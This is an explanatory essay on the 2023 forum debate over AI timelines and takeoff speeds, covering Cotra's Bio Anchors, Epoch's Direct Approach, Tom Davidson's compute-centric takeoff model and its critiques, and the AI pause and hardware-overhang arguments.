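# The LessWrong debate on AI timelines and takeoff in 2023, after GPT-4

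## How forecasts moved after GPT-4, and Epoch's Direct Approach

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability for each year. Timelines became a main subject of argument on LessWrong in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 that March. LessWrong is a public web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, started in 2009. Its members post long essays on reasoning, forecasting and AI, and many also write on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's forum. A fairly small group made most of the quantitative arguments. It included Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research; Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI; and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI.

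Some forecasters predicted when we would have AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Others predicted when we would have transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They also argued about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from partly to fully able to replace humans in cognitive work.

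### Turning computing power into a date

Most of the numerical forecasts had the same basic structure. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train AGI, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year in which they can afford enough. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The largest training runs of 2023 took on the order of 10^25 FLOP.

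The supply of effective compute grows because developers spend more, chips do more computation per dollar, and algorithms improve. Forecasters use this measure, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, to account for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the old performance with a third of the arithmetic, effective compute triples on the same chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the gain from algorithms at about 3.5 times a year, a little over half an order of magnitude (a factor of ten, or OOM).

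Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* states a strong form of the premise, that the availability of useful compute matters more to AI progress than any other factor. AI researchers only partly agree. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, but they gave all five inputs substantial weight.

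The computation needed to train an AGI is hard to estimate because nobody has trained one. Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors, based its estimate on biology. She used six reference points, including the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the computation evolution performed in producing one. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra explained that she was forecasting when the training run would become affordable, as a stand-in for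 when the AI would arrive, which might be earlier or later.

### How far the dates moved, and when

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and her 15% date from 2036 to 2030. This was three months before ChatGPT came out and seven months before GPT-4. Language models had already been beating expectations. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reported that DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad test of exam questions. A panel of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best score to be 63.4% in June 2023.

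In surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, forecasts followed a different pattern, barely moving for six years and then jumping.

| Forecast | Earlier figure | Later figure | Released in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, median for transformative AI | about 2050 (2020) | about 2040 (August 2022) | Chinchilla and other models before ChatGPT |
| Grace and colleagues, 50% date for machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 (2016) | 2060 (2022) | GPT-2, GPT-3 |
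| The same question | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (fall 2023) | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard, Claude |
| 50% date for full automation of all occupations | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (fall 2023) | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard, Claude |

The surveys cannot separate GPT-4's effect on the thirteen-year shift in forecasts from ChatGPT's, because both models were released between one round and the next. Cotra's larger revision came before either release. In November 2023 her median was 13 years away, or about 2036, only four years earlier than her August 2022 median.

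The thirteen-year shift also overstates how much forecasts changed. On the 32 concrete tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. The wording of a question affected the answers more than the year's events did. Researchers asked to name a year for each probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. Respondents also predicted full automation of occupations about 70 years later than machines that can do every task, though the two are nearly the same event. Forecasts still moved earlier overall, since even the 34-year answer is sooner than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast.

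### The Direct Approach

A month before GPT-4, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI without biological comparisons. Cotra had considered extrapolating AI performance directly but set the idea aside because nobody could say which measure of performance to use. Barnett and Besiroglu used loss, the quantity that language models are trained to minimise.

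A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss, measured in nats, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Some of that loss is irreducible because human writing is not fully predictable. The rest, called the reducible error, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

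This remainder, the reducible error, also determines how quickly an ideal judge could tell the model's text from a human's. The judge knows both sets of probabilities, starts at even odds, and reads the text token by token. Each token shifts the logarithm of the judge's odds, on average, by the reducible error. For 90% confidence the odds must reach nine to one, a shift of ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The judge therefore needs about ten tokens if the model's reducible error is 0.22 nats per token, and about a hundred if it is a tenth of that.

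Human judges do worse than this, and Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they are slower by a constant factor:

tokens a human needs ≈ slowdown × 2.2 ÷ reducible error per token

Epoch's Direct Approach rests on the argument that if an expert cannot tell a model's full-length scientific papers from real ones, the model is at least as competent as the people who write them. A model could also be competent without passing for human, just as a program can play superb Go in a style no one would mistake for a person's. Imitating people may therefore take more compute than competence requires, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute needed. The bound is soft because the model's error may not keep falling as past training runs suggest.

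The last step is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this one to more than 400 training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the irreducible part. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

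If a human judge needs 20,000 tokens and is 50 times slower than an ideal judge, the ideal judge needs 400 tokens, so the reducible error must fall to 2.2 ÷ 400, or about 0.0055 nats per token. The split that uses the least compute leaves 45% of that error in the size term and 55% in the data term. This requires about 2.2 × 10^15 parameters and 2.2 × 10^18 tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training would take about 2.8 × 10^34 FLOP, more than a billion times the compute of the largest run of 2023.

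Epoch AI's page for the interactive version of the model gives 306 where Hoffmann and colleagues have 406.4. This is probably a one-digit typo, since the other constants match after rounding. Using 306 lowers the requirement to 1.2 × 10^34. The full formula in the report, however, allows for the judge being wrong one time in ten, which lowers the average evidence gathered to 0.8 × ln 9, about 1.76 nats. The error then has to be smaller, which raises the requirement to about 1.2 × 10^35.

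With these exponents, the compute needed grows as roughly the 6.5th power of the length of text, so a 20% change in the target multiplies the compute by four, and text ten times as long needs about three million times the compute. Barnett's own central range, in his LessWrong post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. One commenter ran both ends of that range through Davidson's takeoff model, in which AI speeds up its own development, and got dates from 2029 to 2044.

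### From 2036 to 2029

Epoch released the interactive model in May 2023. It draws thousands of combinations of inputs and records the year in which effective compute passes the requirement in each. Rose Hadshar, with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, reported an average median of 2036 across five runs with the default settings. The median on Epoch's page is now 2029, with a 57% chance that effective compute passes the requirement by 2030 and a 91% chance by 2100.

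Most of the seven years probably came from changes recorded in Epoch's update log. On 31 July 2023 Epoch began to treat the requirement explicitly as an upper bound, and moved the whole distribution two sevenths of the way toward 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. That lowers the worked case from 2.8 × 10^34 to about 5.6 × 10^31 FLOP. On 20 October Epoch raised its estimate of growth in spending on training runs from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, because it now preferred the trend across all significant runs to the trend for the very largest. It also raised its range for algorithmic progress a little that day.

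A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the two main changes. Epoch's figures for 2023, $61 million for the largest run and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, make 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Let spending grow at the middle of the old or the new range and algorithms improve by 0.4 OOM a year, and the worked case crosses in these years:

| Effective compute required | Spending grows 63% a year | Spending grows 196% a year |
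|---|---|---|
| 2.8 × 10^34 FLOP | 2038 | 2033 |
| 5.6 × 10^31 FLOP (after the July adjustment) | 2033 | 2030 |

The calculation leaves out better hardware, which would bring the dates forward, and Epoch's ceilings on spending and algorithmic gains, which would push them back. The dates also depend heavily on how fast spending grows. If it grows 196% a year, $61 million becomes about $41 billion by 2029, compared with about $1.1 billion at 63%.

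Other changes in the log had the opposite effect. In August Epoch fixed a bug that had made the requirement absurdly low in a few simulations. In January 2024 it stopped assuming that transformative AI must arrive this century.

The page is inconsistent in places. Its technical appendix still has spending growing by about 63% a year, the value from before October, and algorithms improving by 0.55 OOM a year, which matches the staff poll that Epoch dropped in July. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a walk-through from May 2024, reports a default median of 2033, although the log lists no input changes after October 2023. Convergence Analysis may have run a copy with the older spending figures. A citation of "Epoch's median" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the version.

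Epoch states that the output only illustrates what an informed extrapolation would predict and is not its authors' all-things-considered view. Barnett went further in his post, writing that the most likely outcome was that the approach would prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he thought the existing models were probably worse.

### How much weight the method can bear

The scaling law was fitted to models with up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. The worked case extrapolates to over 100,000 times as many parameters and about four million times as much data. Formulas of this type become less accurate outside the range of their data. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula and found errors three to seven times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it. Those tests include only models that someone has trained, so they don't cover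 the scale of the worked case.

The fit was also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that rounding in the printed exponents made the problem worse. In the corrected fit, extra data reduces error faster, with an exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. The compute needed in the worked case falls by a factor of more than 300, to about 8.5 × 10^31 FLOP, almost entirely because less data is needed. When Convergence Analysis put the new constants into Epoch's original notebook, which has different settings from the interactive model, the median moved from 2054 to 2044. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) has since confirmed the practical advice on balancing model size against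 data, but forecasters cannot infer from this what the error will be at 10^32 FLOP.

Epoch's staff guessed the slowdown factor in an internal poll. Their median was 53, with 70% of the probability between about 10 and 290. Raised to the 6.5th power, that range alone covers more than nine orders of magnitude of compute. When Convergence Analysis assumed a judge only two to five times slower than ideal, the median forecast moved from 2033 to 2076. A text ten times longer moved it to 2057.

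Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who reviewed the report for Epoch, doubted the idea of a constant factor. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, pointed out that a judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it, and that real judges probably misread some evidence as well as reading it slowly. He still called the approach elegant and recommended publication.

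The slowdown of human judges relative to an ideal judge could be measured. By the original formula, Chinchilla's reducible error is about 0.25 nats per token, so an ideal judge would need nine tokens to identify its text, and a judge 50 times slower would need about 450, or some 340 words. Barnett and Besiroglu sketched an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time, stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it, and earn rewards for speed and calibration. Epoch's page still describes the slowdown as perhaps the most subjective of its parameters.

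A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* raised a more basic problem. An important new paper goes beyond existing papers, so it is not a typical example of them. A model might match existing papers very well and only be good at restating what is known. Barnett replied that he basically agreed with the criticisms, but thought none of them devastating for a method that only had to improve on Bio Anchors. That seems a fair defence of the method as a framework, but a weak defence of any particular year it forecasts.

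### Forecasters who would not accept the conclusion

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for four months in 2022, ending in October, a month before ChatGPT's release. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier prediction contests. Some of its questions matched inputs of the Direct Approach, so Hadshar put the answers into the May 2023 model.

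| | Epoch's defaults | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median arrival from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Transformative AI by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Transformative AI by 2070, as the forecasters stated it | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending and, close behind it, the rate of algorithmic progress accounted for most of the difference from Epoch's dates. The forecasters expected both to break sharply with the recent trend. If Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's cost is right, the superforecasters' figure for current spending was already too low when they gave it.

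The gap between the last two rows is harder to explain. Different definitions account for part of it, since the tournament counted AI as transformative only if world output grew by more than 15% in a year, whereas the model requires only an affordable training run. But they can't account for all of it, because the same forecasters gave AGI by 2070 just 13% and 25%, on a definition that cheap AI able to substitute fully for human labour would meet. The tournament had no question on how much compute transformative AI requires, so Hadshar had to keep Epoch's estimate, and this is presumably where the forecasters would have disagreed with the model. Their own forecasts were not entirely consistent either, as superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 3.75% chance by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100.

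Much of the discussion has since moved toward earlier dates. In his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander considers a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer plausible and puts the current range at the late 2020s to the 2040s. He finds later dates mainly among people who expect the current approach to AI to fail in the end.

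## Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI would take off

Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach both extend past trends in algorithms and chips, without accounting for AI doing some of the research itself. Davidson (2023) included this effect in an economic model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson circulated a draft in January 2023, and Open Philanthropy published the report on 27 June. It gives a date for AGI, but focuses mainly on how long the final stage of progress towards it would take.

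Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the engineering and reorganisation a task requires, and could finish it within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means there is also enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace the people now doing the task. The definition doesn't require that anyone be replaced, so takeoff could be over while most office workers still had their jobs.

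Davidson's model sets a high starting point for takeoff, which is AI that could do a fifth of the work people are paid for. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so such AI would be worth around $10 trillion a year. Davidson thought the AI of early 2023 could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

### The effective FLOP gap

The basic calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible.

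The upper limit comes from the requirement for AGI itself. Davidson's median, taken from Bio Anchors with small changes, is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He judged that 10^27 FLOP would not be enough for the 20% mark, so the gap must be under 9 OOMs. (The report also derives a limit of 7.5 OOMs from the largest run to date, 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The subtraction actually gives 11.5.)

Within that limit, the evidence is thin and mixed. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, for a total increase of 90,000 times, or about 5 OOMs. An estimate based on human brain size is lower. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points. If that trend is extrapolated "heroically", as Davidson puts it, a brain ten times larger would add 120 points, which would surely be enough to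 cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so this estimate comes to 2 OOMs.

Horizon length, or how long a task runs before the learner finds out whether it did well, could make the gap much wider. If AI can learn a fifth of tasks from ten-second exercises but needs month-long ones for the rest, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude. But the gap could also be narrower, because the parts of a job are hard to separate. An AI good enough to take over a fifth of the work without much reorganisation may be nearly good enough to take over all of it.

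A reviewer of the draft objected to how Davidson combined these estimates. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the gap should run from the easiest task for an AI to the hardest. Comparisons within a single skill can therefore put it far too high or far too low, while comparisons of brain size, or of one language task with another, give only lower bounds. The reviewer thought Davidson should have taken the largest of these lower bounds instead of roughly averaging them. The objection seems right, and it implies a gap wider than 4 OOMs and a slower takeoff than the report's.

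### Speed without help from AI

The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add up. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, and then invest faster. Software doubles every 2.2 years, while FLOP per dollar and world spending on AI chips each double about every three years at first. For a while, the largest training run can also use a growing share of the world's chips. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, then by about 0.4 once that share stops rising. Crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes about eight years, because the rising share supplies one OOM and everything else supplies the other three at 0.4 a year.

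The reviewer doubted that better software multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Scaling laws suggest that transformers, the design behind modern language models, save proportionally more compute over older LSTM networks as training runs get larger. If runs grew from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the gain from switching to transformers would be about 150 times larger than a constant multiplier implies. A few more changes like that would bring AGI much closer than the formula suggests.

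### What happens when AI does part of the work

Davidson's computer simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, adds the feedback. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation's core is three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute using a constant elasticity of substitution, which sets how far more of one input can make up for less of another.

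Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks in a field. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks and get 1/(1−x) times as much done on each. If AI merely keeps pace with them, total output rises by the same factor. If AI does far more than that, output rises further, until the tasks that still need people hold it back. A parameter ρ sets how tightly they do so, and with unlimited AI labour the gain is:

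maximum gain = 1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

If AI automates half the tasks (x = 50%), people can do twice as much on each of the rest. Total output is the average, over all tasks, of output per task raised to the power ρ, with that average then raised to the power 1/ρ. If AI matches what people now do per task, total output doubles. If AI's output per task is unlimited, the automated half adds almost nothing to the average, because a huge number raised to the power ρ = −0.5 is almost zero. The average is then 0.5 × 2^−0.5, or about 0.354, and total output is 0.354^−2, or 8 times what it was. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and by 6.6 if AI does a hundred times as much per task as people now do. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4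 to 64.

In his LessWrong post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that by the start of takeoff AI would have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and would be speeding that research up by 1.3 to 1.8 times. Both figures are near the bottom of what the formula allows, so the feedback starts small, and the large gains come when few tasks are left for people.

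Machines and equipment do some tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs without extra equipment would multiply world output by only about 6, but hardware research by about 100. In software research, the computing power for experiments serves as the equipment.

### From eight years to three

| Calculation | Length of takeoff | What changes |
|---|---|---|
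| Toy model | 8 years | A gap of 4 OOMs, crossed by human investment alone |
| Full model without automation | 12 years | More realistic delays in turning money into progress |
| Full model, best guesses | 5 years | AI does a growing share of research and raises world output |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years | A smaller typical gap, and research that may be easier to automate than other work |

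The last step comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws inputs at random, as Epoch's interactive model does. Davidson redrew any combination implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This rules out a wide gap if AGI needs relatively little compute, so the median gap falls from 4 to 3.3 OOMs and takeoff shortens to about four years. It shortens by another year because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI might already be doing much more than 20% of the research by the time it could do 20% of all work.

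Davidson also reran the analysis with a median AGI requirement 100,000 times lower.

| | Median requirement 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Median date of full automation | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |

The takeoff figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The report gives the first 90th percentile as 11 years in one passage but 12.5 years in its tables.

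Lowering the requirement moves the date by almost ten years but changes the median takeoff by little more than one year. The date therefore depends heavily on the Bio Anchors estimate, while the prediction of a short takeoff would hold even if that estimate were far off. Bio Anchors itself gave 2053 with the same requirements. Davidson's model gives a date ten years earlier because it includes AI's own contribution, assumes higher spending, and lets a trained AI think for longer as a substitute for a larger training run. The last assumption proved to be a good one, since the reasoning models that companies have released since late 2024 work this way.

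Davidson expected superintelligence, AI far better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks, less than a year after AGI. He assumes that about 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He then supposes that each doubling is a hundred times harder by the time of AGI, and so takes 4 million researcher-years. A tenth of the computers that trained the AGI could run about 100 million copies of it, which would do that much work in two weeks, though Davidson allows a month for the doubling.

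### Why a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner

Suppose AGI requires 10^36 FLOP regardless of the gap. With a gap of 2 OOMs, AI reaches the 20% mark at 10^34 FLOP. With a gap of 4 OOMs, it reaches that mark at 10^32 FLOP, years earlier, and from then on it speeds up research and attracts investment. Takeoff lasts longer because it starts much sooner, and AGI also arrives sooner. According to Davidson's LessWrong post, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed AGI by about three years.

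This holds only if nothing else changes. If takeoff is slow because organisations find AI hard to use, the same difficulty would weaken AI's contribution to research, and AGI could come later. A critic on the EA Forum who read the simulation's code also found that it bases the requirements for the easiest tasks on the size of the gap between 20% and 100% automation. If the requirement for AGI rises from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP while the 20% mark stays at 10^32, the requirement for automating 5% of tasks falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. Investors then wake up about two and a half years earlier because the hardest tasks have become harder. There is no good reason to expect this in the real world, and it exaggerates the effect of a wide gap.

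### Objections and replies

Forecasters took the model seriously but did not fully trust it. Ege Erdil gave it 50% credence, and a LessWrong reviewer later called it "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

The hundred million researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, and they would get in each other's way. Davidson's model includes both problems. Under its best-guess settings, doubling the research effort at any one time speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^0.7, or about 1.6. If the exponent is 0.1 instead, extra researchers add almost nothing, and full automation comes about five years after the best-guess date of 2040. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) returned to the large amount of computing that experiments need and the months it takes to train a new model from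 scratch, and concluded that both have possible workarounds. Neither limit rules out a fast takeoff, but no one has tried the workarounds at that scale.

Davidson's model omits training data. He concedes that this could bias the result in either direction, depending on how quickly developers can produce more data. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* asks for evidence that AI-generated data would accurately reflect the real world, both in individual examples and in their overall distribution. This matters most for long tasks, where records of good work are scarce.

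The model also assumes that AI is deployed as soon as it is capable. Davidson argued that AI companies can quickly use AI in their own research because regulators and wary customers wouldn't hold them back. He expected delays in the wider economy, with about ten years between AI actually doing 20% of tasks and doing 95%. The reviewer of the draft pointed out that delays also matter within AI research, since ever-faster growth requires the time between an improvement and its use to shrink toward zero, and Davidson had not argued that it would. He did lengthen his personal estimates by about 30% to account for delays of this kind.

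The model assumes that investment grows at one rate before the wake-up and at a higher rate after it, assumptions Davidson calls "hacky". In the simulation, the wake-up came around 2034. By June 2023 Scott Alexander thought that date was far too late and was unsure whether the wake-up had already happened. An earlier wake-up means earlier AGI, so the model's AGI date of 2043 already looked late when the report came out.

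Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) deals with this weakness by modeling how investors put AI's earnings into more chip factories. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it handles this process better than Davidson did. But as far as he could tell, GATE in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people at research, an omission he considered fatal. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely. GATE therefore can't serve as an independent check on the feedback that Davidson's short takeoff depends on.

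Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejected the assumption that progress would follow a smooth curve. They argued that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans went to the moon, and that a comparable jump could take AI past people with little warning. Davidson replied that part of this argument fits his framework. A model three times larger takes about ten times the compute, so the comparison suggests a tenfold gap, which growth in effective compute could close within a year or so. He also expected AI to be useful in many fields before it leads in all of them, because its strengths are much more uneven than an ape's. He put the probability of a discontinuity near human level at about 6%, defining it as a single jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

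The reviewer of the draft took the possibility more seriously, and would not have been shocked if a new prompting trick or a change of architecture had provided the remaining progress within a few years. Davidson's final estimates partly allow for this. His median stayed at three years, but he gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of under about four months and a 10% chance to one of more than 20 years.

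### Later evidence on the feedback loop

Whether AI research can speed itself up without more chips depends mainly on how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative software research doubles. From past data, Davidson estimated 1.25 times, which makes software about 2.4 times as efficient. If AI does the research, and more efficient software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, then the next doubling of research requires twice the work but has about 2.4 times the workforce. Each doubling therefore takes about 16% less time than the last. If the figure were 0.8, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and progress would slow down. The evidence that the figure is above 1 is weak, since Davidson called the spending data behind the estimate shaky.

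Davidson's later papers narrowed the question to the software feedback loop. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separated it from the loops that work through better chips and greater chip production. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a roughly 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same period. That is less dramatic than the near-vertical curve in the 2023 simulation. The paper calls its model "extremely basic", and Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the specific numbers.

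Economists have not settled the matter either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still leaves to future work estimating from data when the acceleration would sustain itself once the loop includes the wider economy. The existence of a loop proves little by itself, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which have long helped engineers design better chips.

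By 2026 companies could look for the effect in their own work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading developers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested the most creative part of that research by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task. With ρ at −0.5, a weakness like this matters a great deal, because the tasks AI does badly limit overall progress.

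The same month, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If the other 12% represents the share of research that AI had fully automated, Davidson's formula gives a speed-up of between 1.14 and 1.47 times, and the low end would be hard to detect in any index of capabilities. Code changes are only a rough proxy for research tasks, and AI also helped with many of the 88%. Still, the finding is roughly what his model would produce before takeoff begins, so it is evidence against the view that AI was already speeding up its own development quickly, but it is not much of a test of the model.

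In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so the gain could be modest or large. The October finding rests on measurements, so it deserves more weight until Google DeepMind publishes newer ones.

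## The autumn pause debate and the hardware overhang

The shorter takeoff is, the less time people have to correct a dangerous fault in one AI system before a much stronger one replaces it. Some writers concluded that developers should pause. Others feared that a pause would make takeoff even shorter, because the progress it held back could arrive all at once afterwards.

The public argument began on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Almost 32,000 people have signed the letter, calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety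 protocols. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute said it did not want to stop all AI research or the use of existing systems. The signatories also did not ask chipmakers to stop, and much of the later criticism concerned that omission.

That September the EA Forum hosted a series of essays called *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. None of the invited writers defended a halt of just six months, since companies might need that long to prepare their next large training run anyway. David Manheim wanted a multilateral agreement to stop large runs, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023). Yudkowsky had already called for a worldwide moratorium with no end date. Other writers discussed a fixed or annually rising cap on the size of training runs.

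Others preferred a conditional halt, in which a developer carries on until its models reach a stated level of danger, then stops until its safeguards catch up. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) how companies could commit to such conditions in advance. It expected voluntary commitments to be too weak on their own.

### From a pause to a jump

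A hardware overhang is computing capacity that is available for training runs but not yet used in them. Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, made the risk of an overhang a central argument against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She expected governments to stop large training runs but not chip development, because chips have many other uses. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and developers could use all the accumulated gains in their next run once it ended. Developers make AI safer largely by finding and fixing problems in one generation before they build the next. Belrose therefore thought that almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) came from fast jumps in ability.

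She counted only hardware, which improves by a factor of 16 in ten years if performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Better algorithms and bigger budgets make the jump much larger. Suppose a pause lasts four years, algorithms double in efficiency every year, and budgets would also have doubled every year.

| | Growth over four years at the usual rates | Growth if the pause halves technical progress and freezes budgets |
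|---|---|---|
| Hardware | ×3 | ×1.7 |
| Algorithms | ×16 | ×4 |
| Effective compute on the old budget | ×48 | ×7 |
| Budget | ×16 | ×1 |
| Effective compute on the new budget | ×780 | ×7 |

Effective compute would also grow 780-fold over four years without a pause, by a factor of about 5.3 each year, but the pause would make that growth happen in one step.

A pause could easily slow the technical progress too. AI companies are major customers for advanced chips, so chipmakers would earn less and have less reason to develop better ones. Researchers would have fewer large runs for testing new algorithms, and investors might put their money elsewhere. The starting rates are also uncertain, and with the slower ones in Davidson's model, the figure of 48 falls to about 9.

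How dangerous the jump would be depends on where it starts. Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI would take 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from the 20% mark, a 780-fold jump, or 2.9 orders of magnitude, would cover most of that distance, and a sevenfold jump would cover about a fifth of it. Starting from GPT-4, even a 780-fold jump would have ended well short of the 20% mark on Davidson's best guess, though probably beyond it on his alternative assumption that AGI needs 100,000 times less compute.

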